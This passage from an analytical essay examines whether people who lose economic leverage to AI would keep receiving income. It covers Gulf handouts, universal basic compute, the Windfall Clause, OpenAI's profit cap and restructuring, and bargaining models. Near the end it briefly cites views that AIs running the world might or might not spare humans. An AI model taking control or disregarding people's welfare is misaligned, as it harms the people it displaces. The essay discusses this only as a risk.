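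The Arab uprisings of 2011 gave Gulf rulers such a reason. Three days after Tunisia's president fled in January, Kuwait's emir promised every citizen 1,000 dinars (about $3,500) and free basic food for more than a year, officially to mark national anniversaries. Bahrain's king announced 1,000 dinars (about $2,650) for each family shortly before a planned day of protest. Saudi Arabia promised about $130 billion in housing, bonuses and other benefits, or nearly $7,000 for each citizen, and created 60,000 security jobs. In Bahrain the money didn't stop the protests, and the government crushed them with the help of Saudi troops.

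After oil prices fell, the Saudi government cut state employees' allowances in September 2016, restored them the next April as discontent grew, and suspended a cost-of-living allowance in 2020. The size of a payment may also matter. Cordella and Onder (2020), in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, conclude that sharing a large part of oil wealth can prevent conflict while sharing a small part can set it off, and that direct payments to people prevent it best.

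The Gulf also shows that doing useful work isn't enough to secure money from the state. Foreigners do most of the private-sector work in Kuwait and Qatar, but they received none of the 2011 grants. They have little leverage, even though the economy depends on them, because strikers risk deportation and employers can easily replace them. Citizens, whose work the state needed much less, got the money because they belonged to the nation and could threaten its rulers. Non-producers might still belong to the nation but lose the power to threaten its rulers.

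Iran came closest to a nationwide basic income. In December 2010 the government raised the very low prices it had set for fuel and bread, and began paying almost everyone 455,000 rials a month, then worth about $45. It left the amount unchanged while consumer prices rose more than fivefold over the next decade, so the payment became nearly worthless even though no one abolished it.

### A slice of computing power

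Altman's "universal basic compute" is meant to give people something more valuable than cash. In 2024 he proposed giving everyone a share of a future model's computing power, saying, "You own like part of the productivity," according to Business Insider's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income*. His February 2025 essay *Three Observations* also suggests a "compute budget" for everyone on Earth, but adds that making AI very cheap might be enough.

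Later that year Sam Altman told the comedian Theo Von that each of the world's eight billion people might get a trillion tokens to use, trade or pool with others, according to Rude Vulture's *Sam Altman explains how people will generate wealth if AI does everything*. A token is a piece of text, about three quarters of an English word, and AI companies charge by the token. If he meant a trillion a year, the total would be about 500,000 times the yearly rate at which Google said it was processing tokens in late 2025. The writer Nicolle Weeks reports that in April 2026 he said he had lost some of his faith in basic income and preferred shared ownership "in compute or in equities or something else."

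He has never explained exactly what a person would hold. Futurism describes the idea as free access for people who can't afford AI tools, which would amount to an account with a company. It could also mean a monthly voucher for computing time that the holder could sell, or part-ownership of the machines. The investor Scott Stanford similarly complains, in *Americans Deserve a Dividend From AI Companies’ Riches*, that plans for public stakes in AI companies don't specify how a citizen would hold her stake or receive money from it.

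A voucher for computing time would be hard to save, because a data center can't store unused hours for later. Someone who didn't need her allowance would have to sell it before it expired, and if millions of others were selling too, she might not get much for it.

A fixed number of tokens would last longer but lose most of its market value. Altman estimates in his essay that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. If tokens sold for $1 per million, a trillion of them would bring in $1 million today but only $10 after five years of that decline, though they would still do the same work.

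Owning part of the machines would not avoid the problem. At the 30% annual loss that Albrecht assumes, $1,000 worth of chips would be worth $168 after five years, so owners would have to spend much of their income on replacements. A government could instead promise everyone a fixed share of whatever computing power existed. But like basic income, this allowance would depend on someone's willingness to go on paying, in this case for new chips.

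A compute allowance would also be easier to switch off than an income. The company that runs the machines could do it by changing a setting, either by its own choice or on a government's orders. In July 2024 OpenAI blocked developers in China from using its models through its paid service. Governments can also stop people from reaching their money, as Canada's did in 2022 when banks froze more than 200 accounts linked to the truckers' protests. But a person can withdraw cash and keep it, whereas the company has to supply computing power each time she uses it.

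A company could also quietly give a recipient a slower or weaker model. OpenAI's policy paper of April 2026, quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, argues that taking part in the AI economy should depend on having useful and affordable AI, not on access to the most powerful models. That may be sensible where the strongest models are dangerous, but it means the allowance might not buy the models the richest companies use.

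If people could freely sell their compute allowance, it would work mostly like cash, except that they would have to sell it before they could pay rent. Some would want much more computing power than others. OpenAI reports that the typical heavy user of ChatGPT uses seven times as much as the typical user. With $500 in cash, either could buy as much as they wanted and spend the rest on food.

A compute allowance would be better than cash if companies bought so much computing power that ordinary people couldn't get any at a reasonable price. If it were a fixed share of all computing power, it would also grow with the AI economy, without anyone having to vote for an increase. People would need to keep the right to future allowances even if they sold this month's. Growiec and colleagues warn that universal basic capital would stop reducing inequality if people could sell or accumulate their holdings,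 and Russia's vouchers show how quickly poor people might sell such holdings.

A compute allowance could replace some of the leverage workers now have. If ordinary people held most of the world's computing power, they could refuse to sell it to a company or government that mistreated them, much as workers go on strike. But refusing would have little effect if that company or government ran the data centers, because it could use the machines anyway.

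## Are companies' promises to share a windfall binding?

An AI company could promise people part of its profits without waiting for a legislature to act. A windfall pledge costs the company nothing unless it becomes extraordinarily rich, so the company might sign one early, when a windfall looks unlikely and goodwill is useful. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) sets out a detailed design for such a pledge. OpenAI, which had announced a limit on its own investors' profits a year earlier, helped pay for the work.

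### What a company would owe

Under the Windfall Clause, a company's payment depends on its yearly pre-tax profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. O'Keefe and colleagues treat a profit of 1% of gross world product as the start of a windfall. Their example payment scale works like income tax brackets.

| Part of the profit, as a share of world output | How much of that part the company gives away |
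|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Apple's profit in 2018 was about 0.06% of world output, so it would have owed nothing. Only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned enough to reach the second bracket, and O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that would have reached the third.

Suppose a company's profit equals 2% of world output. It owes nothing on the first 0.1% of world output, 1% of the next 0.9%, and 20% of the remaining 1%. That adds up to 0.209% of world output, or a little over 10% of its profit. The world now produces about $110 trillion a year, so the company would earn $2.2 trillion and give away about $230 billion. Shared equally, that is $29 for each of the world's eight billion people.

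If the company's profit reached half of world output, it would owe about 22% of world output, or $3,000 per person at today's level of production. This would transform the lives of very poor people, but it is less than a tenth of what American wages provide per resident. The payment would grow with the economy because the clause entitles people to a share of the profit. If world output were ten times as large, each person would get $30,000.

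The brackets apply to each company separately, so the total owed depends on how many companies share the windfall. One company with 9% of world output would owe about 1.6% of world output. Ten companies with 0.9% each would together owe 0.08%, a twentieth as much.

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that companies could afford to sign because a windfall is unlikely and far away. In one of their examples, a company has a 1% chance of owing $488 billion every year from 2060 onward. Discounted at 10% a year, the expected cost is about $650 million today. By comparison, Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor in 2015, gave away $447 million that year. But signing becomes more expensive as a windfall becomes more likely, and they warn that companies may then lose interest.

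### Why a court might enforce it

The company would sign an agreement with a distributor, an organization that would receive the money and spend it for people's benefit. If the distributor promised something in return, such as setting up programs and publicizing the company's generosity, the agreement would be an ordinary contract.

American courts generally don't enforce promises to make gifts, but they are more willing to enforce promises to charities. O'Keefe and colleagues rely on an influential summary of contract law, the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, under which a promise to a charity is binding even without proof that the charity acted on it. Not all courts follow that rule. In 1989 the highest court in Massachusetts refused to enforce a dying man's spoken promise of $25,000 to his synagogue, which had done little more than put the money in its budget. O'Keefe and colleagues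 point out that California and New York also require the charity to have acted on the promise. A distributor that had hired staff and started programs would therefore be in a stronger position. The small payments due in the second bracket would also help, because a company that had paid for years would struggle to claim that it never meant to be bound.

Shareholders might sue to stop the payments, since directors are supposed to act in the company's interest. Judges in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, assess a decision by its expected cost when the directors made it. Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg stock options in 2005, when the company was worth about $100 million, and he later made more than $5.3 billion from them. The options were probably reasonable when the board granted them, though $5.3 billion would have been absurd pay for running a company of that size.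 Shareholders would also normally have to sue within three years of the company signing the promise, long before any windfall.

This is a good argument that an American court would uphold the clause under present law, though O'Keefe and colleagues accept that judges might depart from precedent for so unusual a contract. Even if a court upheld the clause, people could still be left without money.

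### Who could sue, and for what

The distributor could sue a company that stopped paying, but the people meant to benefit usually couldn't, because they would not be parties to the contract and American courts rarely let members of the public enforce an agreement made for the public's general benefit.

The mining company Union Minière made huge profits in the Belgian Congo from uranium for the first atomic bombs. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalization, it offered the colonial government money worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 prices for social welfare. The governor turned it down because he didn't want to draw attention to how much the company had earned, and the Congolese could do nothing about it.

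People would also struggle to sue a distributor that wasted the money. Usually only a state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, can sue a charity's managers for misusing funds, and O'Keefe and colleagues note that attorneys general have little incentive to do so. They discuss a proposal by the legal scholar Geoffrey Manne that a charity's charter give an outside organization the right to monitor its managers and sue them. Another remedy is to make the distributor a "Windfall Trust" with every living person as an equal beneficiary, so that anyone could hold the trustees to account. But the trustees would normally decide whether to sue the company, and few people would go to court over $29.

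### Ways around the contract

The company and the distributor could agree to change the terms. A distributor that was short of money might give up a huge but uncertain payment for a smaller one now. If the same people ran both organizations, nobody negotiating would have a strong reason to refuse.

A company could also try to earn its profits through another firm. O'Keefe and colleagues propose binding the parent company and counting the profits of all its subsidiaries together. If the company sold its AI to a firm that had not signed, the sale price would count as profit, so part of it would still go to the distributor. But the engineers and founders could leave and start a new company without the pledge, and investors might prefer that company because it could pay them more.

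Some companies could avoid paying without a trick, because they could become enormously valuable while making no profit. According to The Paypers' *OpenAI files confidential IPO registration with SEC*, OpenAI expects to spend $85 billion more than it takes in during 2028, even if its sales double from the year before. A pledge based on profit would bring in nothing that year. O'Keefe and colleagues mention that a pledge could avoid this problem by basing the payment on the company's market value or by paying the distributor in shares.

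A company that changes its legal home is still bound by its contracts, but the move can weaken the courts and governments that might enforce them. After a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's $56 billion pay package in January 2024, Tesla's shareholders voted to reincorporate in Texas. In 2025 Delaware made its corporate law friendlier to controlling shareholders, partly to stop other companies from leaving. O'Keefe and colleagues recommend choosing courts with a wide reach and a good record of enforcing judgments, and setting up trusts in several countries so that the company could cut off any trust a government had seized.

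The company's home government could take the money first, because a private contract can't override a tax. O'Keefe and colleagues would let an independent body release the company from its pledge if a fair worldwide tax had replaced it. A national tax would be worse for foreigners, since most of the money would probably stay in the country that collected it.

Finally, the company might be too powerful for any court to control. The company in the example above would earn $2.2 trillion a year, more than two fifths of what the American federal government now raises. It could bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers, or use better AI than its opponents to win in court. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest requiring the company to pay the distributor's legal fees and to give the distributor shares in the company and access to any AI that would help the company in court. But a company that could ignore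 a judgment could refuse to do these things too. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge this and say that one contract can't keep the rule of law intact.

### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, benefits all of humanity. By 2019 it needed billions of dollars for computing power and salaries, more than it could expect from donations. OpenAI (2019) therefore announced a subsidiary, OpenAI LP, that could take money from investors but would limit what they earned. First-round investors could get back at most 100 times what they put in, and OpenAI expected lower limits for later rounds. Any returns above the limits would belong to the nonprofit.

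The cap therefore worked as a windfall pledge. If OpenAI became worth many trillions, most of the value would go to an organization with a duty to benefit everyone. But OpenAI negotiated the cap separately with each investor and gave no figure for the later rounds. It also said in the announcement that "we may update our implementation as the world changes."

*Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, an online forum post, cites 2023 reports that OpenAI's cap on investors' returns would rise by 20% a year from 2025, and adds that OpenAI had not acknowledged the change. At that rate, a limit of 100 times the investment would pass 1,000 times in 13 years. The company and its investors could agree on such a change without involving the people who might have received the excess.

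In 2024 OpenAI planned to go further and end the nonprofit's control of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review that October, and California's, Rob Bonta, also investigated. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI replied in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petitioners had misunderstood its plans and its commitment to its mission. That spring, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control.

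Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it money, sued it. The Paypers reports that a court dismissed his suit in 2026 because he filed too late. Time limits on lawsuits would protect a windfall pledge from shareholders who wanted to cancel it, but they can also stop someone from enforcing one.

### What replaced the cap

OpenAI completed a reorganization on October 28, 2025, in which its business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and its nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation received a 26% stake worth about $130 billion at the time, while Microsoft held roughly 27% and employees and other investors held 47%. All of them own ordinary shares with no limit on what they can earn.

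The foundation also received a warrant, a right to get more shares later. If the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, the foundation will get "significant additional equity," with more shares for a larger rise. The company was worth about $500 billion when the foundation received the warrant, so a tenfold rise would value it at about $5 trillion, or more if it had issued new shares by then.

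Whether the foundation gained or lost depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Suppose the old caps had limited investors to a combined $1 trillion, and investors received everything up to that limit. The foundation's share would then have been as follows.

| Total paid out by the company | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Value of a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
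| $1 trillion | Nothing | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion, plus any shares from the warrant |

The $1 trillion is invented, and a different total would move the point at which the old cap starts to pay more than the new arrangement. With any total, the new arrangement pays more if OpenAI is only moderately successful, and the cap pays more if OpenAI earns a windfall, unless the warrant is generous enough to make up the difference, which would take a very generous one.

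### What the attorneys general required

Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity." The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the terms Jennings obtained in return for not objecting. The foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. The foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model. The company must let the foundation use its technology.

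The California Attorney General (2025) signed a separate agreement with OpenAI that neither side can end without the other's consent. OpenAI must give 21 days' notice before the foundation agrees to a change of control, a change in the company's mission, or a move of either headquarters out of California. Either side can take a dispute to a court in San Francisco. The agreement gives the attorney general no veto over these changes, but he could still sue under California's charity laws. The foundation's board may also give up the special shares that provide its control.

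Neither attorney general's published conditions set how much the foundation must give away each year, or to whom. They mainly protect safety and the foundation's control. Bonta's agreement also opens with OpenAI's commitment to create jobs in California and bring in tax revenue. An attorney general naturally cares about such things because they benefit the state's voters, but most of humanity lives elsewhere. Jennings represents all of humanity under Delaware law, but answers to the voters of a state of about one million people.

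The officials did achieve something the beneficiaries could not have achieved themselves, because OpenAI had planned to take control away from the nonprofit and changed the plan after they intervened. It is less clear how much that control matters. At the start, seven of the foundation's eight board members also sat on the company's board, though one of them was supposed to leave the company's board within a year. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chaired the safety committee. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the control is "illusory", since nothing showed that the nonprofit had ever held the business to its values.

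### Was the promise broken or traded?

In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, Mowshowitz argues that the restructure robbed OpenAI's nonprofit, which had owned most of the future profits of a company worth well over $500 billion and ended up with 26% of it. He concedes that OpenAI's original plan would have been much worse. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, he thinks a fair price would have left the nonprofit with more than half the company, because it was selling its claim on the trillions that OpenAI might earn if AGI goes well.

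OpenAI presents the change as an exchange. Its board chair writes in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) that the foundation now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives." Under the cap, the nonprofit might have waited many years and received nothing. The foundation can sell ordinary shares or borrow against them, and it gains whenever their price rises. The deal also made it easier to raise capital. SoftBank, a Japanese investor, could have cut its promised $30 billion by $10 billion if OpenAI didn't reorganize by the end of 2025. Jennings hired an independent financial adviser to examine the terms, and neither attorney general objected to them.

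The foundation did receive something valuable in return, but it gave up the most in the situation a windfall pledge is meant for, in which one company earns a large part of the world's income and most people need a share of it. The best defense of the trade is that the old promise might not have survived until then. The cap had reportedly already loosened, investors wanted it gone, and the people it was meant to benefit couldn't enforce it. A pledge that its parties can easily weaken is worth less than its terms suggest, so $130 billion in shares may have been a good price for it, but the same weakness is a reason not to rely on the next pledge.

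### The foundation's stake now

At the end of 2025, the OpenAI Foundation held $140.2 billion in OpenAI shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The total of about $167 billion made it the largest charity in the United States, according to a New York Times report relayed in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year, or 0.025% of its holdings.

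That comparison is a little unfair, since the foundation received its shares only in late October. In May 2026 it promised more, pledging $250 million to help workers and economies disrupted by AI, according to Next Wave Wire's *OpenAI's $250 Million Jobs Push Arrives* (2026), which cited Reuters. Some of that money is for research into AI's effects on jobs, and the foundation decides who gets the rest. A worker who loses her job can apply for help if a program exists, but she has no claim on the foundation.

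The foundation's share of the company has probably shrunk. In March 2026 OpenAI completed a $122 billion funding round that valued it at $852 billion. If the foundation bought none of the new shares and nothing else changed, its stake fell from 26% to about 22%. New investors would dilute it further. So would a stake for the American government, which OpenAI was discussing with the Trump administration in June, according to Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion*.

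At the $1.25 trillion valuation that OpenAI is now seeking, a 22% stake would be worth around $280 billion. Paying out 5% of that each year would give each person on Earth less than $2. To pay everyone $1,000 a year at the same payout rate, the foundation would need a stake worth $160 trillion, so OpenAI would have to be worth more than six times the world's annual output.

### Other pledges and the Windfall Trust

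The Windfall Trust, a nonprofit that works on how to share AI's gains, has published an essay called *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*. The essay argues for letting AI systems own property and sign contracts, because they would then work harder and invent more. To address the resulting inequality, it proposes taxing large fortunes, whether people or AIs hold them. If AIs kept their own earnings, a pledge based on a company's profits would not cover that income, but a tax could.

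Companies have kept smaller promises. Before going public in 2004, Google said it would devote about 1% of its equity and profits to charity, and O'Keefe and colleagues report that it followed through the next year. That share is similar to what large American companies usually give, and Google still had to win over customers, employees and regulators at the time.

Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all of Anthropic's founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. At Anthropic's present value this could amount to many billions of dollars, but the pledge is personal and doesn't commit the company to share its profits. The founders choose which causes to support, and anyone who buys their shares isn't bound by the pledge.

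## Why would the powerful keep paying people who can neither fight nor strike?

A company that signs a windfall pledge and a legislature that creates a basic income both promise to pay later, when the recipients may have no way to enforce the promise. Economists and political scientists studied this commitment problem long before AI, mostly to explain revolutions and wars. Their models leave out a great deal, but each gives a condition under which a promise is credible.

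### Why rulers gave people votes as well as money

During the nineteenth century, the wealthy minorities that ruled much of Europe gave poorer men the vote, and taxes then increased. In Britain they rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to almost 19% in 1927. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, the economists Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) ask why rulers gave up power when they could have kept it and bought off the poor. They argue that the poor wouldn't have believed the money would keep coming.

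In their model, a rich minority governs and the poor majority can overthrow it. A revolution always succeeds but destroys some of the country's wealth. In calm years it would destroy so much that nobody attempts one, but in dangerous years the poor could gain from it. The rulers see which kind of year it is, then either give everyone the vote or keep power and decide how much to pay the poor out of taxes. In calm years they pay nothing, because they face no threat of revolution.

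Suppose a poor family earns 10 a year, and the rulers can add at most 5 by taxing themselves, because at higher rates the rich would move their wealth out of the tax collector's reach. The family would have 13 a year after a revolution and 15 in a democracy, where the poor majority would vote for the full payment every year. If a payment next year is worth nine tenths of the same payment now, a steady income is worth ten times its yearly amount. Revolution is then worth 130 to the family, and democracy is worth 150.

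Now suppose the rulers keep power and pay the full 5 in every dangerous year. To a family deciding in a dangerous year whether to revolt, this arrangement is worth 105 + 45q, where q is the chance that any later year is dangerous. If one year in five is dangerous, it is worth 114, and the rulers can prevent a revolution only by giving up power. If four years in five are dangerous, it is worth 141, and the payments are enough to prevent one. The payments become enough when q reaches about 0.56.

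A population that can threaten its rulers nearly all the time doesn't need the vote to get paid. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, built a welfare state before it became a full democracy, while Britain and France extended the vote.

The British record fits the model fairly well. Riots broke out repeatedly between 1811 and 1830. When the prime minister, Earl Grey, introduced the first reform in 1831, he said that nobody opposed universal suffrage more than he did, and explained, "The Principal of my reform is to prevent the necessity of revolution." But Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, competition between elite factions and pressure from the middle class probably contributed too, especially to votes for women. Women alone could hardly have threatened a revolution, so their case suggests that rulers sometimes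 share power for reasons other than fear.

After the Transition, q could fall close to zero. The rulers in the model would then pay nothing and have no reason to offer the vote. People in democracies already have the vote, and the model assumes that nobody can take it back, because it is hard to exclude people from politics once voters have formed parties. Rulers have sometimes done so anyway. France introduced universal male suffrage after the 1848 revolution, took the vote from 2.8 million men in 1850 and had a coup in 1851. Taking the vote away is hard partly because the people who lose it can strike or riot.

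Votes are still worth more than a promise of money. As Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) point out, political institutions influence who will have power tomorrow as well as who gets paid today. People who don't want to share therefore also have a reason to attack those institutions.

The powerful may also distrust the public. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), explaining the economics prize won by Acemoglu, Robinson and Simon Johnson, describes rulers who choose institutions that make their countries poorer because those institutions let them take more for themselves. Such institutions often last because of a commitment problem. People could offer to compensate a ruler for stepping aside, but he has no guarantee that they would pay once he had gone. The owners of AI companies could have the same worry about voters. They might accept a modest, permanent public stake in their companies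 if they could be sure that voters wouldn't demand the rest five years later.

### Bargaining with someone who is about to get stronger

War usually destroys things that both sides could have shared by making a deal. The political scientist Robert Powell shows in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that a deal can be impossible even if both sides know everything about each other, because one of them is about to become much stronger.

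The same arithmetic applies to ordinary people and the owners of AI. Suppose the two groups share an economy that produces 100 a year, and a year's delay again reduces a payment's value by a tenth, so all output from now on is worth 1,000 today. Either group can force a showdown, such as a general strike or a revolt, which destroys a fifth of that value and leaves the rest to the winner. This year ordinary people would have a 70% chance of winning, so a showdown is worth 560 to them (70% of 800). Next year, with automated factories and police, the owners would have a 95% chance of winning.

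From next year, the owners could get 760 by force (95% of 800), so nobody would believe a promise that left the owners with less. That leaves 240 for everyone else, which is worth 216 today. Even if the owners also handed over everything the economy produces this year, their offer to avoid a showdown now would come to 316. People would do better to force a showdown while they can, although both groups would prefer a deal that people could trust.

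Powell's general condition is that bargaining fails when

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

Here B is the value of everything the two sides have to divide, M₁ and M₂ are what the rising and declining sides could each secure by force, t is the current year, and δ is how much next year counts compared with this one. The left-hand side measures how fast power is shifting, and the right-hand side is what the two sides save by not fighting. In the example, the shift is 444 and the saving is 200. Powell shows that the revolutions Acemoglu and Robinson analyze, and some civil wars and coups, follow the same logic.

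The outcome is different if power shifts slowly. If the owners' chance of winning rose from 30% to only 40% in a year, they could credibly offer up to 712, so nobody would need to fight. Powell describes a model by James Fearon in which one side takes a little more territory each year and grows stronger as it does so. That side always leaves the other just enough that fighting isn't worthwhile, so war never comes.

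In theory, the declining side gets at least as much in total from such a series of deals as it could have won by fighting at the start, but most of it comes in the early years. Once the owners' chance of winning reached 95%, people would get between 4 and 24 of the 100 units produced each year, depending on who made the offers. To live as well as before, they would need to have saved from the earlier payments and kept those savings safe.

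A slow Transition would also make it harder for people to notice when they should resist. Nobody knows these probabilities, and a family that has just received a larger check has little reason to join a general strike.

### How secure is property that its owner can't defend?

Powell's two sides fight over income that neither has yet received. Retired people with houses and shares have a different problem, since they already own something and want to keep it. The economist Herschel Grossman, in *The Creation of Effective Property Rights*, treats the security of what they own as the result of effort on both sides:

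share kept = 1 / (1 + θ × attack ÷ defense)

Attack and defense are the time and effort each side spends. The number θ, between 0 and 1, measures how effective an hour of attack is compared with an hour of defense, and good locks and good laws lower it. The owner keeps all her property if nobody attacks. If θ is 0.5, she keeps two thirds when both sides make the same effort and a sixth when the attacker makes ten times as much effort as she does.

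Most people's belongings are safe most of the time, so Grossman looks for reasons why nobody would attack. An attack may have a high fixed cost, whatever the owner does. Law or custom may add protection beyond the owner's own. People who expect to deal with each other again may hold back. Or the owner may defend her property so well in advance that an attack isn't worth the trouble. *Swords or Plowshares?* (Grossman and Kim, 1995) studies this last possibility with a model that lets people divide resources among weapons, fortifications and production. In one possible outcome, nobody buys weapons and all property is completely secure. According to Grossman's later summary, this requires attack to be fairly ineffective compared with defense.

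Non-producers would be badly placed to use the last two kinds of protection, because they would have little to spend on defense and the people with the best machines would have no need to deal with them again. They would depend on the first two, a fixed cost and the protection of the law, but in Grossman's account either must be large relative to what the property is worth. A court strong enough to protect a cottage may be unable to protect it after its land has become a hundred times more valuable.

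Small thefts can also grow. In Grossman and Kim (1995), *Predation and Accumulation*, one family lives partly by taking from another. While the thieves are much poorer than their victims, the victims find it cheaper to put up with the losses than to prevent them. But the thieves get richer with each generation and the victims' property becomes less safe, until one generation pays for proper defenses. The victims in this model still have enough wealth to do that, but non-producers who tolerated a small cut in their payments every year might not by the time they tried to resist.

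Models of conflict also give one reason for hope, because people with little else to do may be more willing to fight. *Economics of Conflict* (2006), a survey, explains that when two sides compete for everything they jointly produce, the less productive side spends more on weapons because it gives up less production by doing so. In the simplest version, a side a quarter as productive as its rival wins two thirds of the time. Millions of people without jobs could spend more time protesting than people with jobs do.

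But in that model, a unit of resources buys either side the same amount of weaponry. If machines made and operated the weapons, an unemployed person's free time would be of very little use against them. The same survey notes that when one side has no arms, the other can take everything with almost no effort.

### A simple condition for getting paid

These models have a common core, which is that a payer compares the cost of paying with the cost of refusing. It can be written as one condition. A payer honors a payment T as long as

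T ≤ W + F + P + G

W is the loss the recipients can impose on him by withholding work, and F is the loss they can impose by force. P is the loss that third parties, such as courts, lenders and other governments, would impose on him if he defaulted. G is the value he puts on paying, whether out of conscience, affection or habit.

This is a simplification, and nobody could measure the terms precisely. The following numbers, for one recipient over one year, are invented.

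| | Before the Transition | After W and F collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Payment due (T) | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Lost work (W) | $14,000 | $100 |
| Force (F) | $5,000 | $200 |
| Third parties (P) | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| The payer's own wish to pay (G) | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Total cost of refusing | $22,000 | $3,300 |

Before the Transition, the payer would save $20,000 by refusing but lose $22,000, so he pays. Afterward he would lose only $3,300, and he could cut the payment by five sixths without regretting it. This is true even if he is no greedier than before, since G is the same in both columns.

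The condition has no separate term for votes because voters can choose the payer. If elections work, non-producers could elect a government that values their income highly, making G large. But elections work only if governments that lose leave office, and removing one that refused would require soldiers and officials to stop obeying it. Their disobedience counts toward W and F, which shrink when machines do their work.

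Real payers can also refuse part of a payment. A government that would face riots if it abolished a pension might face only grumbling if it let inflation reduce it by 3% a year. It would compare the saving from each small cut with the trouble that cut alone would cause, so the total in the last row overstates how well recipients are protected.

People who can neither fight nor strike may still have savings that the powerful want. *Why do elites extend property rights* (2024) argues that elites sometimes give other people secure property to encourage them to invest. This motive could outlast the need for workers, since AI companies currently raise enormous sums from outside investors. But it protects only people who have something to invest, and many poor families don't. The paper also concludes that elites from a minority group have less incentive to extend property rights, which makes extending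 them harder in divided societies.

Whether P would be large depends mostly on whether courts could neglect weak owners without alarming strong ones. If they could, people's claims would have to depend almost entirely on G.

### Would it be cheap enough to do anyway?

Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that G might be all that is left. Once people without capital have no leverage, he writes, supporting them is charity, even if a government does it through taxes. The AI researcher Nikola Jurkovic, whom he cites, says that either someone gives charity to these people or they die. But Mowshowitz thinks the cost would be small relative to total wealth, so private donors might be able to pay it. If a small group ended up in control, he would expect it to share something, but not enough to make people anywhere near equal.

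The numbers above show how much this could help. Suppose output per head grows a hundredfold, from $100,000 to $10 million a year. A living-standard claim of $20,000 a year would fall from 20% of output per head to 0.2%, while a share claim fixed at 20% would rise from $20,000 to $2 million a year.

| If output grows a hundredfold | Payer would honor up to | Living standard ($20,000) | Fixed share ($2 million) |
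|---|---|---|---|
| P and G stay the same in dollars | $3,300 | Cut | Cut |
| P and G also grow a hundredfold | $300,300 | Paid in full | Cut |

If output rose a hundredfold, P and G together would have to rise only about sevenfold to keep the living standard safe, but more than 600-fold to keep the fixed share safe.

Not every owner would have to be generous. If all income went to owners of capital, and the owners of 1% of that capital gave away a fifth of their income, they would provide 0.2% of output, enough to support everyone at $20,000. The other owners would only have to leave the donors and the recipients alone. Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on keeping AI under human control, has made a similar argument about AIs that might one day run the world. He thinks even a faint concern for people could be enough, since sparing them would take so few resources.

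Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for more than twenty years, thinks the low cost of supporting people is very little evidence that the powerful would do it. In a 2024 essay, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, he notes that the Earth catches about half a billionth of the Sun's light. The same fraction of the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, would be about $77, yet Arnault doesn't send $77 to every stranger who asks. Yudkowsky is equally dismissive of legal claims, and in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, he compares relying on human property law to waving a handwritten card at the sea.

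Much of the disagreement is about who the payer would be. Yudkowsky has in mind AIs that don't care about people at all, for which even one cent would be too much to pay. Most human owners have relatives, friends and some sympathy for strangers. The argument that the powerful will keep paying because it costs them little is therefore much stronger if people still control the machines.

Even then, goodwill has limits, and foreign aid gives a rough measure of them. Aid is the nearest thing to a payment that depends on G, because the recipients can't vote in the donor country or strike against it. Rich countries give about 0.3% of their national income in aid, although some of that buys influence and would belong under other terms. At $10 million per head, 0.3% is $30,000, which would cover the living standard with a little to spare.

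But in the early 1960s, when these countries were much poorer, they gave about 0.5%, so their aid has grown more slowly than their income. Several of them, above all the United States, cut aid sharply in 2025, so recipients can't count on it from one year to the next. The economist Paul Novosad thinks people are becoming less willing to pay for a generous welfare state, and Mowshowitz agrees. Mowshowitz hopes this is because people feel they don't have enough themselves, in which case abundance would partly reverse it.

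The gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe could weaken goodwill too. If people lost control of the state, the payer might be an institution whose decisions no longer reflected anyone's sympathies. The argument from cheapness works only if G stays above zero for as long as people need the money.

### The land and energy that people use

Cheap support also depends on the things people need staying cheap. Machines could make more clothes, medicines and houses, but not much more land. They might also compete with people for land and the energy people use on it.

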